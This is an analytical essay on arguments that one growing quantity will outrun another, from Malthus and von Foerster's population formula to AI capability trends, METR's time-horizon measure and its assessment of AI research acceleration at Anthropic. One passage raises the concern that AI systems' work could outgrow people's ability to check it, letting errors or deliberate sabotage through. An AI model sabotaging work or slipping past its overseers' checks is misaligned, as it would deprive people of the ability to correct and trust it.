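# Arguments that one growing quantity will outrun another: their record in predicting catastrophe, and their use about AI capability and oversight

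## How an argument from unequal growth works

A race argument is a claim that one growing quantity will overtake another that has to keep up with it, and that catastrophe will follow. In the best-known example, from 1798, the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population grows by doubling while food grows only by equal additions, so most people will always live close to hunger. Later writers have made the same kind of argument about oil, metals and pollution, and recently about artificial intelligence.

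Malthus, in *An Essay on The Principle of Population*, took his rate of population growth from the United States, where land was plentiful, people married early, and numbers had doubled in 25 years. He knew of faster cases. A later edition mentions 15 years in the back settlements and an estimate of ten years by William Petty, and Malthus kept to 25 so as to stay on the safe side. He was generous about food as well. He supposed that Britain could double its produce in the first 25 years, which he thought as much as anyone could ask, and could then add the same amount again in every later period of 25 years. Seven million people with food for seven million would become, after a century, 112 million people with food for 35 million. For the world as a whole he set the two series side by side:

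| Years from start | Population | Food | People per unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 225 | 512 | 10 | 51 |
| 300 | 4,096 | 13 | 315 |

Malthus let food grow without limit in this table. The result comes entirely from how the two series grow, since anything that doubles at regular intervals will eventually pass anything that grows by equal additions, however slow the doubling. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian of Rome grants that the conclusion is inescapable given the premises and unlimited time, but he objects that basically all of the premises were at least a little wrong.

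The population column in Malthus's table shows only what would happen if nothing checked population growth. He did not expect 4,096 people to share food for 13. He thought population could never actually get ahead of food, because misery and what he called vice would constantly hold it down. The harm he had in mind was permanent poverty. Many later race arguments are bolder because they include a date at which things go wrong.

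### Three shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. Such a quantity always takes the same time to double, as Bartlett explained in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*. If k is the growth rate as a fraction per year, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / k, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. Malthus's doubling time of 25 years corresponds to growth of about 2.8% a year.

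| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 100 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 2.7 |
| 2.8% | 25 years | 16 |
| 5% | 14 years | 132 |
| 10% | 7 years | 13,781 |

Bartlett illustrated how late a limit becomes noticeable by imagining bacteria that double every minute. A bottle that holds one bacterium at 11:00 is full at noon, so it is half full at 11:59 and only about 3% full at 11:55.

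Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst expanded on Malthus's theory in 1838 by putting it into mathematical terms, and his name is now attached to the logistic equation. In the textbook form that the biologist Mallet gives, the growth rate per head is r(1 − N/K), where N is the population, K the ceiling (ecologists call it the carrying capacity) and r the growth rate when N is tiny. Here is a quantity that starts out nearly doubling each period, under a ceiling of 100:

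| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

Up to period 3 the two columns differ by about 6%, which is within the margin of error of a lot of real data, but by period 10 they differ by a factor of eleven.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case, this rate is proportional to the quantity's size.

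| Year | Size | Growth rate | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50 years |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 25 years |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 12.5 years |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 6.25 years |
| 100 | infinite | | |

No physical quantity can become infinite, so even a hyperbolic curve that fits past data well must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity. The curve doesn't show when or why it will fail.

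World population has looked like more than one of these curves. Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, reports that it nearly doubled between about 900 and 1300, then doubled roughly three times between 1798 and his own day, or about once every 72 years. The doubling time shrank, as it does on the hyperbolic curve. But he also reports that growth began to slow about twenty years before he wrote, as expected on the logistic curve. A forecaster fitting a curve in 1960 would therefore have chosen a different one from a forecaster today.

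### The four premises

An argument that one growing quantity will outrun another and cause a catastrophe needs four claims, each of which can be wrong for a different reason. A difference in growth rates is not enough by itself.

1. Growth: the faster quantity keeps its pace. This is false if the quantity levels off before it reaches the slower one. The historian at ACOUP thinks Malthus went wrong here, because he measured population at the start of the demographic transition, the shift in which death rates fall first and birth rates only later. Each society that has gone through it has had that burst of growth once. Malthus took it for a permanent rate.

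2. Supply: the slower quantity cannot speed up, be stretched or be replaced. Any one of the three is enough to make the premise false. In More, in *Limits of Limits to Growth*, a fiercely anti-Malthusian essay, the mechanism is price: as copper gets scarcer it gets dearer, and people then look for new deposits, recycle, use less of it and find substitutes. Shipbuilders who had worried about timber went over to iron and steel.

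3. Harm: the shortfall is catastrophic. This is false if a shortage only raises prices, lengthens queues or leaves the least valuable uses unserved. ACOUP compares two farming societies that have both hit their food ceiling at 3,000 calories a head. In one, people live in mud huts without pottery; in the other they have tiled roofs, good crockery and clean water from an aqueduct. On a basic Malthusian analysis the two are in the same position.

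4. Response: nobody acts in time. This is false if people see the shortfall coming and change course. Sometimes the warning itself is what moves them, and then it is a self-defeating forecast, one that fails to come true because people acted on it. Malthus did consider a response. He saw that many people put off marriage for fear of poverty, but he believed that such restraint almost always led to vice, and so he counted the remedy as one more harm.

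The growth and supply premises together imply the crossing, and the harm and response premises turn the crossing into a catastrophe. The two pairs are logically separate, so a person can be right that demand for something will pass its supply in a certain year but wrong that anything terrible will happen then. A catastrophe is also poor evidence that a crossing took place. For example, ACOUP doubts that the Black Death, which looks Malthusian because it killed a large part of a crowded Europe, would have been dramatically less lethal if the population had been 10 or 15% smaller. Trade routes, dense cities and a new germ seem to have mattered more.

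Since all four premises have to hold, the whole argument is less likely to hold than its weakest premise. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion about 41%. But the premises are probably not independent. A rising price brings out new supply and also serves as a warning, so the supply and response premises will tend to fail together. A government too weak to respond is probably also too weak to soften the shortage when it comes. Supply and response also overlap, since a city that builds a reservoir because someone forecast a drought makes both premises false. The multiplication is therefore mainly useful as a check on anyone who has argued hard for the crossing and taken the other premises for granted.

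### The crossing date

When both quantities grow exponentially, the date at which the faster one overtakes the slower takes a few lines to derive. Let demand start at D0 and grow at rate gD, and let supply start at a higher level R0 and grow at a lower rate gR. After t years demand is D0·e^(gD·t) and supply is R0·e^(gR·t). At the crossing date T they are equal:

D0·e^(gD·T) = R0·e^(gR·T)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln D0 + gD·T = ln R0 + gR·T, and so

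T = ln(R0/D0) / (gD − gR)

The numerator measures how much room is left at the start, and the denominator how fast demand is closing it. (The rates here are continuous ones. A quantity that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.69.)

If a use occupies 10% of a fixed resource and doubles every year, then R0/D0 is 10, gR is zero, and T = ln 10 / ln 2, which is 3.3 years. If the resource turns out to be twice as large as everybody thought, the ratio becomes 20 and T becomes 4.3 years. Doubling the resource adds one year, and multiplying it by a thousand would add only ten. This is why proponents of race arguments are so often unmoved by news of large discoveries. In general, each doubling of the resource adds ln 2 / (gD − gR) years, which is a short time only where demand grows much faster than supply.

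The formula compares a level of use with a level of capacity, such as traffic with the width of a road. A stock that people use up, such as oil in the ground, needs a different calculation, because past use reduces what is left. An APS notice of Bartlett's collected papers gives the lifetime of such a stock as (1/k)·ln(kR/r0 + 1), where R is the size of the stock, r0 is the present yearly use and k is the growth rate of that use. If yearly use starts at 10% of the stock and doubles every year, the stock lasts 3.0 years, compared with ten years at constant use.

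How far can one trust a crossing date? That depends mostly on the denominator. The table gives T in years for a demand that starts at a tenth of supply:

| Supply growth per year | Demand grows 5% a year | Demand doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 | 3.3 |
| 2% | 77 | 3.4 |
| 3% | 115 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 230 | 3.5 |
| 4.5% | 461 | 3.6 |
| 5% | never | 3.6 |

In the right-hand column, a forecaster could be badly wrong about supply growth, within this range, and still get the year nearly right. In the middle column, an error of one percentage point can move the date by a century. If someone estimates supply growth at 3%, give or take one point, the central estimate is 115 years and the range is 77 to 230, so the crossing could come 38 years early or 115 years late. If the error is two points, the range has no upper limit.

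Errors in the starting sizes get worse in the same way. When demand doubles yearly, a twofold error in R0 shifts the predicted crossing by one year, but when the growth rates are one percentage point apart, it shifts the crossing by 69 years.

Larger models can be sensitive in the same way. In 1972 a group at MIT published *The Limits to Growth*, a book built on a computer model in which population and industry grow and then collapse. According to More, two mathematicians, Vermeulen and De Jongh, examined the model in 1976 and found that changing three parameters by 10% each, starting in 1975, averted the collapse in population. More is hostile to the book, and a sensitive model isn't necessarily wrong. But to judge a predicted crossing date, a reader needs the two growth rates and the error on the difference between them.

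A distant date also weakens the argument, because all the premises have to stay true for the whole of T. ACOUP points out that pre-industrial farming populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before the population reached its ceiling.

### When the slower quantity depends on the faster one

The two quantities often affect each other's growth, which the account so far has left out. More people eat more food, but they also clear more land and occasionally invent better ploughs.

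The demographer Joel Cohen expressed this in a pair of equations in 1995. In the version on a Grinnell College teaching page, population P grows at the rate r·P·(K − P), so growth slows as P nears the carrying capacity K. K changes in proportion to the change in population: dK/dt = c·dP/dt. The outcome depends on c, the number of extra people that one more person makes it possible to support. If c is above 1, each additional person adds more capacity than they use, perhaps because doctors cure more when more of them work together. If c is between 0 and 1, which the Grinnell page calls the most realistic range for human populations, each person adds some capacity but less than they need. If c is below 0, each person reduces the capacity, for instance by using up natural resources.

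In the worked example, use starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, and the resource starts at 10 units. If each extra unit of use leads to half a unit of new resource, the crossing comes after 4.2 years instead of 3.3. At nine-tenths of a unit, it comes after 6.5 years. At one full unit, the gap stays at 9 units and the crossing never comes, even though use still doubles every year. Above one unit, the gap widens. The formula for T doesn't apply here because it treats gR as fixed, while here the resource grows faster as use grows.

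In Cohen's equations, population does not overtake its ceiling when c is between 0 and 1, because its growth slows as it approaches the ceiling. The result is closer to what Malthus feared, a long period in which the room left for growth keeps shrinking. A value of c above 1 gives hyperbolic growth for as long as it lasts.

It may not last, and much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is over whether it will. Cohen let c fall as population grew past a certain size. Stutz found that Cohen's model fits estimates of world population over two thousand years surprisingly well, but objected that capacity in the model can never fall. In his own version, consumption also reduces capacity, and this loss rises faster than population does, so beyond some size each additional person lowers capacity. Past values of c are then a weak guide to its value at population sizes not yet reached.

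In *Homage to Malthus, Ricardo, and Boserup*, Richerson and Boyd draw a lesson from models of this kind that seems right. Technology raises the carrying capacity and environmental damage lowers it, so the outcome depends on the sizes of the two effects, which have to be measured. An analyst who leaves out the effect that works against their conclusion has assumed that conclusion from the start. They give the example of *World Dynamics*, a forerunner of the *Limits to Growth* model. *World Dynamics* left out technological progress, and when Boyd added it in 1972, the results could change completely.

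The race arguments about AI have the same structure. One is that developers' demand for training text grows with their computing power, faster than people write new text, so progress will stall for lack of data. Another is that the money and electricity needed for each new generation of AI systems grow faster than the available funding and generating capacity. The argument with the gravest conclusion is that the amount and difficulty of AI systems' work grow faster than people's ability to check it, so dangerous errors or deliberate sabotage will get through. The usual reply, that AI systems can do much of the checking themselves, is in effect a claim that c is at least 1.

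## Whether the faster quantity keeps growing

People who defend the growth premise nearly always point to a curve that has fitted the past well. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a curve in *Science* that closely fitted two thousand years of world population and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

### The forecast of infinite population

The three engineers disagreed with the usual assumption in biology. In the logistic equation crowding lowers the growth rate, as it does for fruit flies that compete for the food in one milk bottle. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so the engineers supposed that a larger population might cope better with nature than a smaller one. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. They made the rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population, and let the data settle the value of k. Solving that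 equation gives

N = C / (t0 − t)^k

where t is the date, C is a constant and t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite.

They collected estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, threw out those that seemed to copy one another, and kept 24. Then they used least squares, which finds the constants that make the squared errors as small as possible, and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

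The 0.87 of a year puts the date in mid-November. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve, and the stated error on the date was 5.5 years either way. Because k is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the simplest hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also considers what earlier rulers would have forecast with the same formula and the data of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the paper's date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The error shrank as the data grew, and by 1960 the forecast extrapolated only 4% beyond the last observation. The paper is partly a joke (it suggests sending people into space without a re-entry permit), but this test is a serious kind of evidence, and many modern forecasts have less.

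Von Foerster and his colleagues predicted that their descendants would die from crowding, not hunger. They sided with the optimists of their day, who thought that farming and industry would keep up with any number of people. They argued that technology had done so for over a hundred generations and would probably do so for at least three more. Paul Ehrlich, by contrast, predicted mass famine in 1968. Since von Foerster and his colleagues granted that supply would keep pace, their error has to lie in the growth premise, which makes the case an unusually clean test of it.

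The table compares their formula with the United Nations' estimates of what happened. The two right-hand columns show average yearly growth over the ten years after each date.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula, growth per year | Actual, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
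| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

For forty years the formula's figures stayed within about 12% of the actual population, and until the mid-1990s they were too low. In 1990 the forecast was 5% below the actual population, and someone checking it then might have concluded that it was cautious. By 2020 it was 3.4 times the actual population.

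The growth rates diverged much earlier than the totals did. In the 1980s the formula required growth of 2.4% a year, but actual growth was 1.8%. A total includes all past growth, so it can appear to support a growth premise for decades after the growth rate has begun to fall. The rate is therefore the better first check of whether the premise still holds.

### The fall in fertility

Leaving migration aside, a population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. The formula requires that difference to rise without limit. Deaths cannot fall below zero, so births per head would have had to keep rising, but women can bear only so many children. William Petty's guess at the fastest possible growth, a doubling in ten years, is about 7% a year. The formula's growth rate passes 7% in 2012. If the practical limit is nearer 4%, which few countries have ever sustained from births alone,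 the formula passes it in 2002. So a reader in 1960 could have calculated that the formula would fail some 14 to 25 years before its date, without knowing what would stop the growth.

The birth rate fell from an average of about five children per woman in the 1960s to about 2.3 by the early 2020s. Population had been growing fast because vaccines, cleaner water and better medicine cut deaths, especially among children, while families kept having as many children as before. As more children survived, parents needed fewer births to have the family they wanted. Schooling also made each child more expensive, educated women had more opportunities outside the home, and contraception got cheaper and better. Demographers still argue about how much each of these mattered.

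The *Science* paper that made the forecast urged governments to halve the birth rate and bring families down to a little over two children. The birth rate did fall by roughly half, but it would be hard to credit much of that to one paper's warning. Policy and public alarm probably account for some of the fall, and some governments pushed hard for it, brutally so in China and India. Fertility also fell steeply in Brazil, though, which had no national programme to lower it.

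*The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refits the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If population grows along a simple hyperbola, one divided by the population falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. Yakovenko finds such a line only from about 1700, when he thinks fossil fuels began to matter, and it reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700, growth was slower and followed a different curve. If he is right, the 1960 fit applied a pattern that held for about three centuries to a span of twenty. In the 21st century the data depart from the line, and he replaces the infinite population with a peak in 2030.

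His new curve still has the weakness of leaving out births and deaths. The United Nations, which projects both for each age group, expects the peak in the 2080s. Its method seems much safer, because most of the mothers of the next twenty years are already alive and demographers can count them.

### How much early data show about a ceiling

Fitting a logistic curve instead of a hyperbola gives a poor estimate of the ceiling when the quantity is still far below it. The logistic's proportional growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where N is the quantity and K is its ceiling, so at 10% of the ceiling the rate is only a tenth below its starting value r.

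A forecaster would find K by rearranging the formula to N/K = 1 − g/r, where g is today's growth rate. Suppose the forecaster measures g/r to within 0.1, which is rather accurate for most real data.

| True position | Ratio g/r | True ceiling | Ceiling a forecaster would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ceiling | 0.90 | 10 times present size | 5 times present size to infinity |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 times | 2.9 to 6.7 times |
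| 50% | 0.50 | 2 times | 1.7 to 2.5 times |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.3 times | 1.2 to 1.5 times |

When a quantity is at 10% of its ceiling, the measurements are still compatible with no ceiling. The estimate of the ceiling becomes useful around the halfway point, when everyone can see the slowdown. Logistic growth from 10% to 50% takes ln 9 / r, where r is the initial growth rate, or about 3.2 of the original doubling times. That leaves more than a century to notice the slowdown if the quantity first doubled every 35 years, but about 13 months if it first doubled every four months.

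The same arithmetic is also a reason to doubt claims of a plateau after a few slow months. A growth rate can drop by a tenth because of a bad year, a change in measurement or chance. Fitting a logistic curve always produces a ceiling, and if the last few data points happen to be low, that ceiling tends to be just above them. Real ceilings also move, as the carrying capacity does in Cohen's equations.

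In practice, knowing the mechanism behind a quantity's growth helps more in judging whether it will continue than knowing the curve. In 1960, anyone who asked what population growth consisted of could have seen that there was a limit on births, even though the population data didn't show it.

### The opposite error

Forecasters who have learned to distrust smooth curves can underestimate growth instead. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published experiments in 1975 in which people saw the start of an exponentially growing series and estimated a later value. Most guessed far too low. Someone who continues 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 by adding eight each time reaches 96 after ten more steps, while doubling gives 16,384. During an epidemic or a technological boom, the same habit leads people to expect only a slight increase from one year to the next.

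Some exponential trends in technology have also lasted for decades. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured in 2016 how well one can extrapolate them. They took price histories for 53 technologies, went back to past dates, made the forecast that the data up to then would have supported, and compared it with what followed. In their model, the logarithm of the price moves each year by a steady trend plus a random shock. The simplest version gives a formula for the error. If s is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of years of data and h the number of years ahead, then the expected squared error of the forecast is

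s² × (h + h²/m)

The h comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The h²/m comes from having misjudged the trend itself, because a small error in the yearly rate repeats every year. With ten years of data and shocks of 20%, a one-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.2, a ten-year forecast by 2.4 and a twenty-year forecast by 4.7. (Farmer and Lafond also let a shock in one year carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger.)

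Extrapolating a trend deserves some weight for about as long as the record behind it, and rapidly less beyond that. It can err in either direction, because a trend can speed up as well as stall. But technologies with long price records are probably the ones that did well, so a collection of them will leave out many that stalled early.

### The length of tasks that AI systems can do

The record for artificial intelligence is short. The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and calculates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

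A horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR's uncertainty range for the 50% figure extended to over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of test data.

According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that horizons double about every seven months, or grow 3.3 times a year. METR had noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for that. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimated doubling times fell to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

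The table shows how much the choice matters. It starts from a horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 hours to a working month | From 16 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 24 months | 4.1 years |
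| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months | 1.7 years |

Going from 16 hours to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, so the dates the three trends project for a working month span 14 months. Their dates for a working year span more than two years. The fastest trend is based on the fewest and most recent models. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecaster with two years of data shouldn't put much weight on a four-year projection, whichever trend it uses.

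The gap between success rates, from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, is also 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double at the same pace, a reader who needs 80% reliability should expect everything in the table 10 to 24 months later. The paces do seem roughly equal. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Anthropic's Mythos model, estimates by eye that the 80% horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024 and about every six and a half months over the longer run.

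*METR Time Horizons* expects the fast trend to end, with growth slowing in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks that a program can score and learns from what worked. While reinforcement learning takes up a tiny part of the computing budget, a developer can increase it much faster than the budget grows. Raising its share from 1% to 50% allows 5.6 doublings beyond the budget's own growth. After that, the share can double at most once more, and then reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. This argument is better than one that predicts a ceiling without naming what will run out, though it can still be wrong about what drives growth afterwards.

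The growth of a total can also speed up when none of its parts is growing any faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses as evidence the combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google, which grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eight times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year all along and Anthropic at ten times. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. The total then grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third, though neither company has sped up. Its growth rate levels off as it approaches tenfold. Whether AI as a whole has accelerated therefore depends, as Todd says, on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it makes up most of the total.

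### Testing curves on later data

A fair way to choose between curves is to fit each one to the early data and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with four measures of AI capability. Two were METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI built the other two for itself, one from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

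Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earliest models' results on each measure and scored how well each curve predicted the results of later models. It then added the next data point, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months. The slowest-growing curve was a straight line, which for the time horizon means ordinary exponential growth. The fastest was a hyperbola like von Foerster's, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

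On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards did clearly worse than curves that allow for a speed-up. A pair of straight lines did best overall, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which first came out in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. However, Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

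This is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but weaker evidence about what comes next. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves performed about equally well, so Epoch AI declined to name a growth rate. A pair of straight lines and a hyperbola can be close together for six months and then diverge widely. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

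None of the eight candidate curves levels off at a ceiling, and Epoch AI allowed several of them to bend only upwards. Two of the candidates allow a break to a slower second line, so the test could detect a slowdown that had already happened, but it could not estimate a ceiling. Adding a logistic curve would probably have changed little, because early data show so little about ceilings.

The 1960 population formula would have done well in such a test. It came close for rulers who lived centuries apart, and it stayed within 12% of later data for forty years. Success on later data shows that the pattern had not broken when the data ended, and six months is a short time for a pattern to hold.

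### METR's report on Anthropic

Public tests cover only the models that companies release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also draws on data about unreleased ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR's staff study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores of unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and staff surveys, and they held about fifteen interviews. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they could not try the unreleased models themselves.

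The report's main conclusion was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have been surprising. The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the report, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

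That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is spread, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave little to explain, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The baseline matters just as much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, relays METR's warnings that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. If Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 was a quarter higher than the measured one, the 1.9 drops to 1.5. The figure is also lower, at 1.4, when METR includes models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models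 About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a small blog. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

OpenAI published a study of its own progress later in November. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reports that the study had richer data than METR's and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The two companies may really differ, but a slow start at Anthropic would also explain why the speed-up was large there and small at OpenAI, and for now that explanation looks at least as good.

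Evidence from unreleased models points the other way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the newer internal models score too high to fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, though someone who looked only at public models could argue for that. Adding the internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Scores inside a company can be months ahead of the public record, so published trends may show a change of pace late.

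For the growth premise, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its exact size. If Anthropic hired well or had a good year, the faster pace is a one-time increase that may or may not last. If AI systems are speeding up the research that produces better AI systems, the pace could keep rising, and growth would be closer to hyperbolic. This is von Foerster's argument about cooperating people, applied to researchers and their software. Three years at double the old pace produce as much progress as six years did before. If the pace returns to normal after one year, the three years produce four years' worth, and if it doubles again each year, they produce fourteen. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates from this sort of compounding to superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive.

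METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI but called the number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR reasonably gave this little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run. According to Brinsa, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI systems could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, so people are still part of the loop and can slow it down.

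Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the team had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing parts as key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, and he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. His reason is serious, but the cuts leave readers to take the 80% largely on trust, from a team whose members did not all agree. Mother Jones adds that Anthropic offered one author a job during the project,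 which the author turned down.

The redactions make it especially hard to judge whether growth will reach a limit. For population, the decisive information was the limit on births, which none of the growth curves showed. For AI, the equivalent would be a shortage of something research needs, such as new ideas, computing power for experiments, or data. METR saw no sign that any such shortage would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

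## Whether the slower quantity can speed up or be replaced

Many famous forecasts of shortage were wrong about supply, because people produced more of the scarce thing, used less of it or found a substitute. These responses took from fifteen years to half a century.

### Higher yields

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. India had just had two severe droughts and was living partly on American wheat. Ehrlich doubted that it would ever feed itself.

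Indian farmers were already planting a different kind of wheat. Traditional wheat is tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its heads grow heavy and the plant falls over. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder who had worked in Mexico since 1944, crossed Mexican wheat with short-stemmed plants descended from a Japanese variety. The new plants stayed upright even when heavily fertilised. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, with a record crop in the spring Ehrlich's book came out. The new wheat and rice, together with the fertiliser and irrigation they needed, became known as the Green Revolution.

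World population has grown about 2.3-fold since 1968. Corn production has more than quadrupled, according to *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, on the economics blog Noahpinion. That is roughly three-quarters more corn per person, though much of it goes to animals and fuel. The world's food supply rose from about 2,300 calories per person per day in the late 1960s to nearly 3,000. Noahpinion puts deaths from hunger and malnutrition at about 212,000 in 2019. Famines continued after 1968, and those in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and North Korea killed millions of people, mostly where a war or a government kept food from people who needed it. But these deaths were a small fraction of what Ehrlich predicted, and their causes were different.

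Falling fertility helped later, but it can't explain why Ehrlich was wrong about the 1970s. The world's population grew by almost a fifth during that decade, and people could still eat because harvests grew faster.

Noahpinion argues that Ehrlich's main mistake was to ignore that people would deliberately work against the trends he described. Borlaug and his colleagues had worried about food for decades and had chosen their careers because of it. This explanation is less comforting than the one optimists sometimes give, that shortages more or less solve themselves. Borlaug didn't think he had solved the problem. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he estimated that the new crops could feed the world for about three decades if countries used them fully, and he urged governments to slow population growth in the meantime.

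### Invention

Short wheat is of little use without nitrogen fertiliser, and the factories that make it were a response to an older warning. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the wheat-eating nations were in danger of not having enough to eat. He reckoned that farmers could add at most 100 million acres to the world's wheat land, which at the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre would feed the growing number of bread-eaters until 1931.

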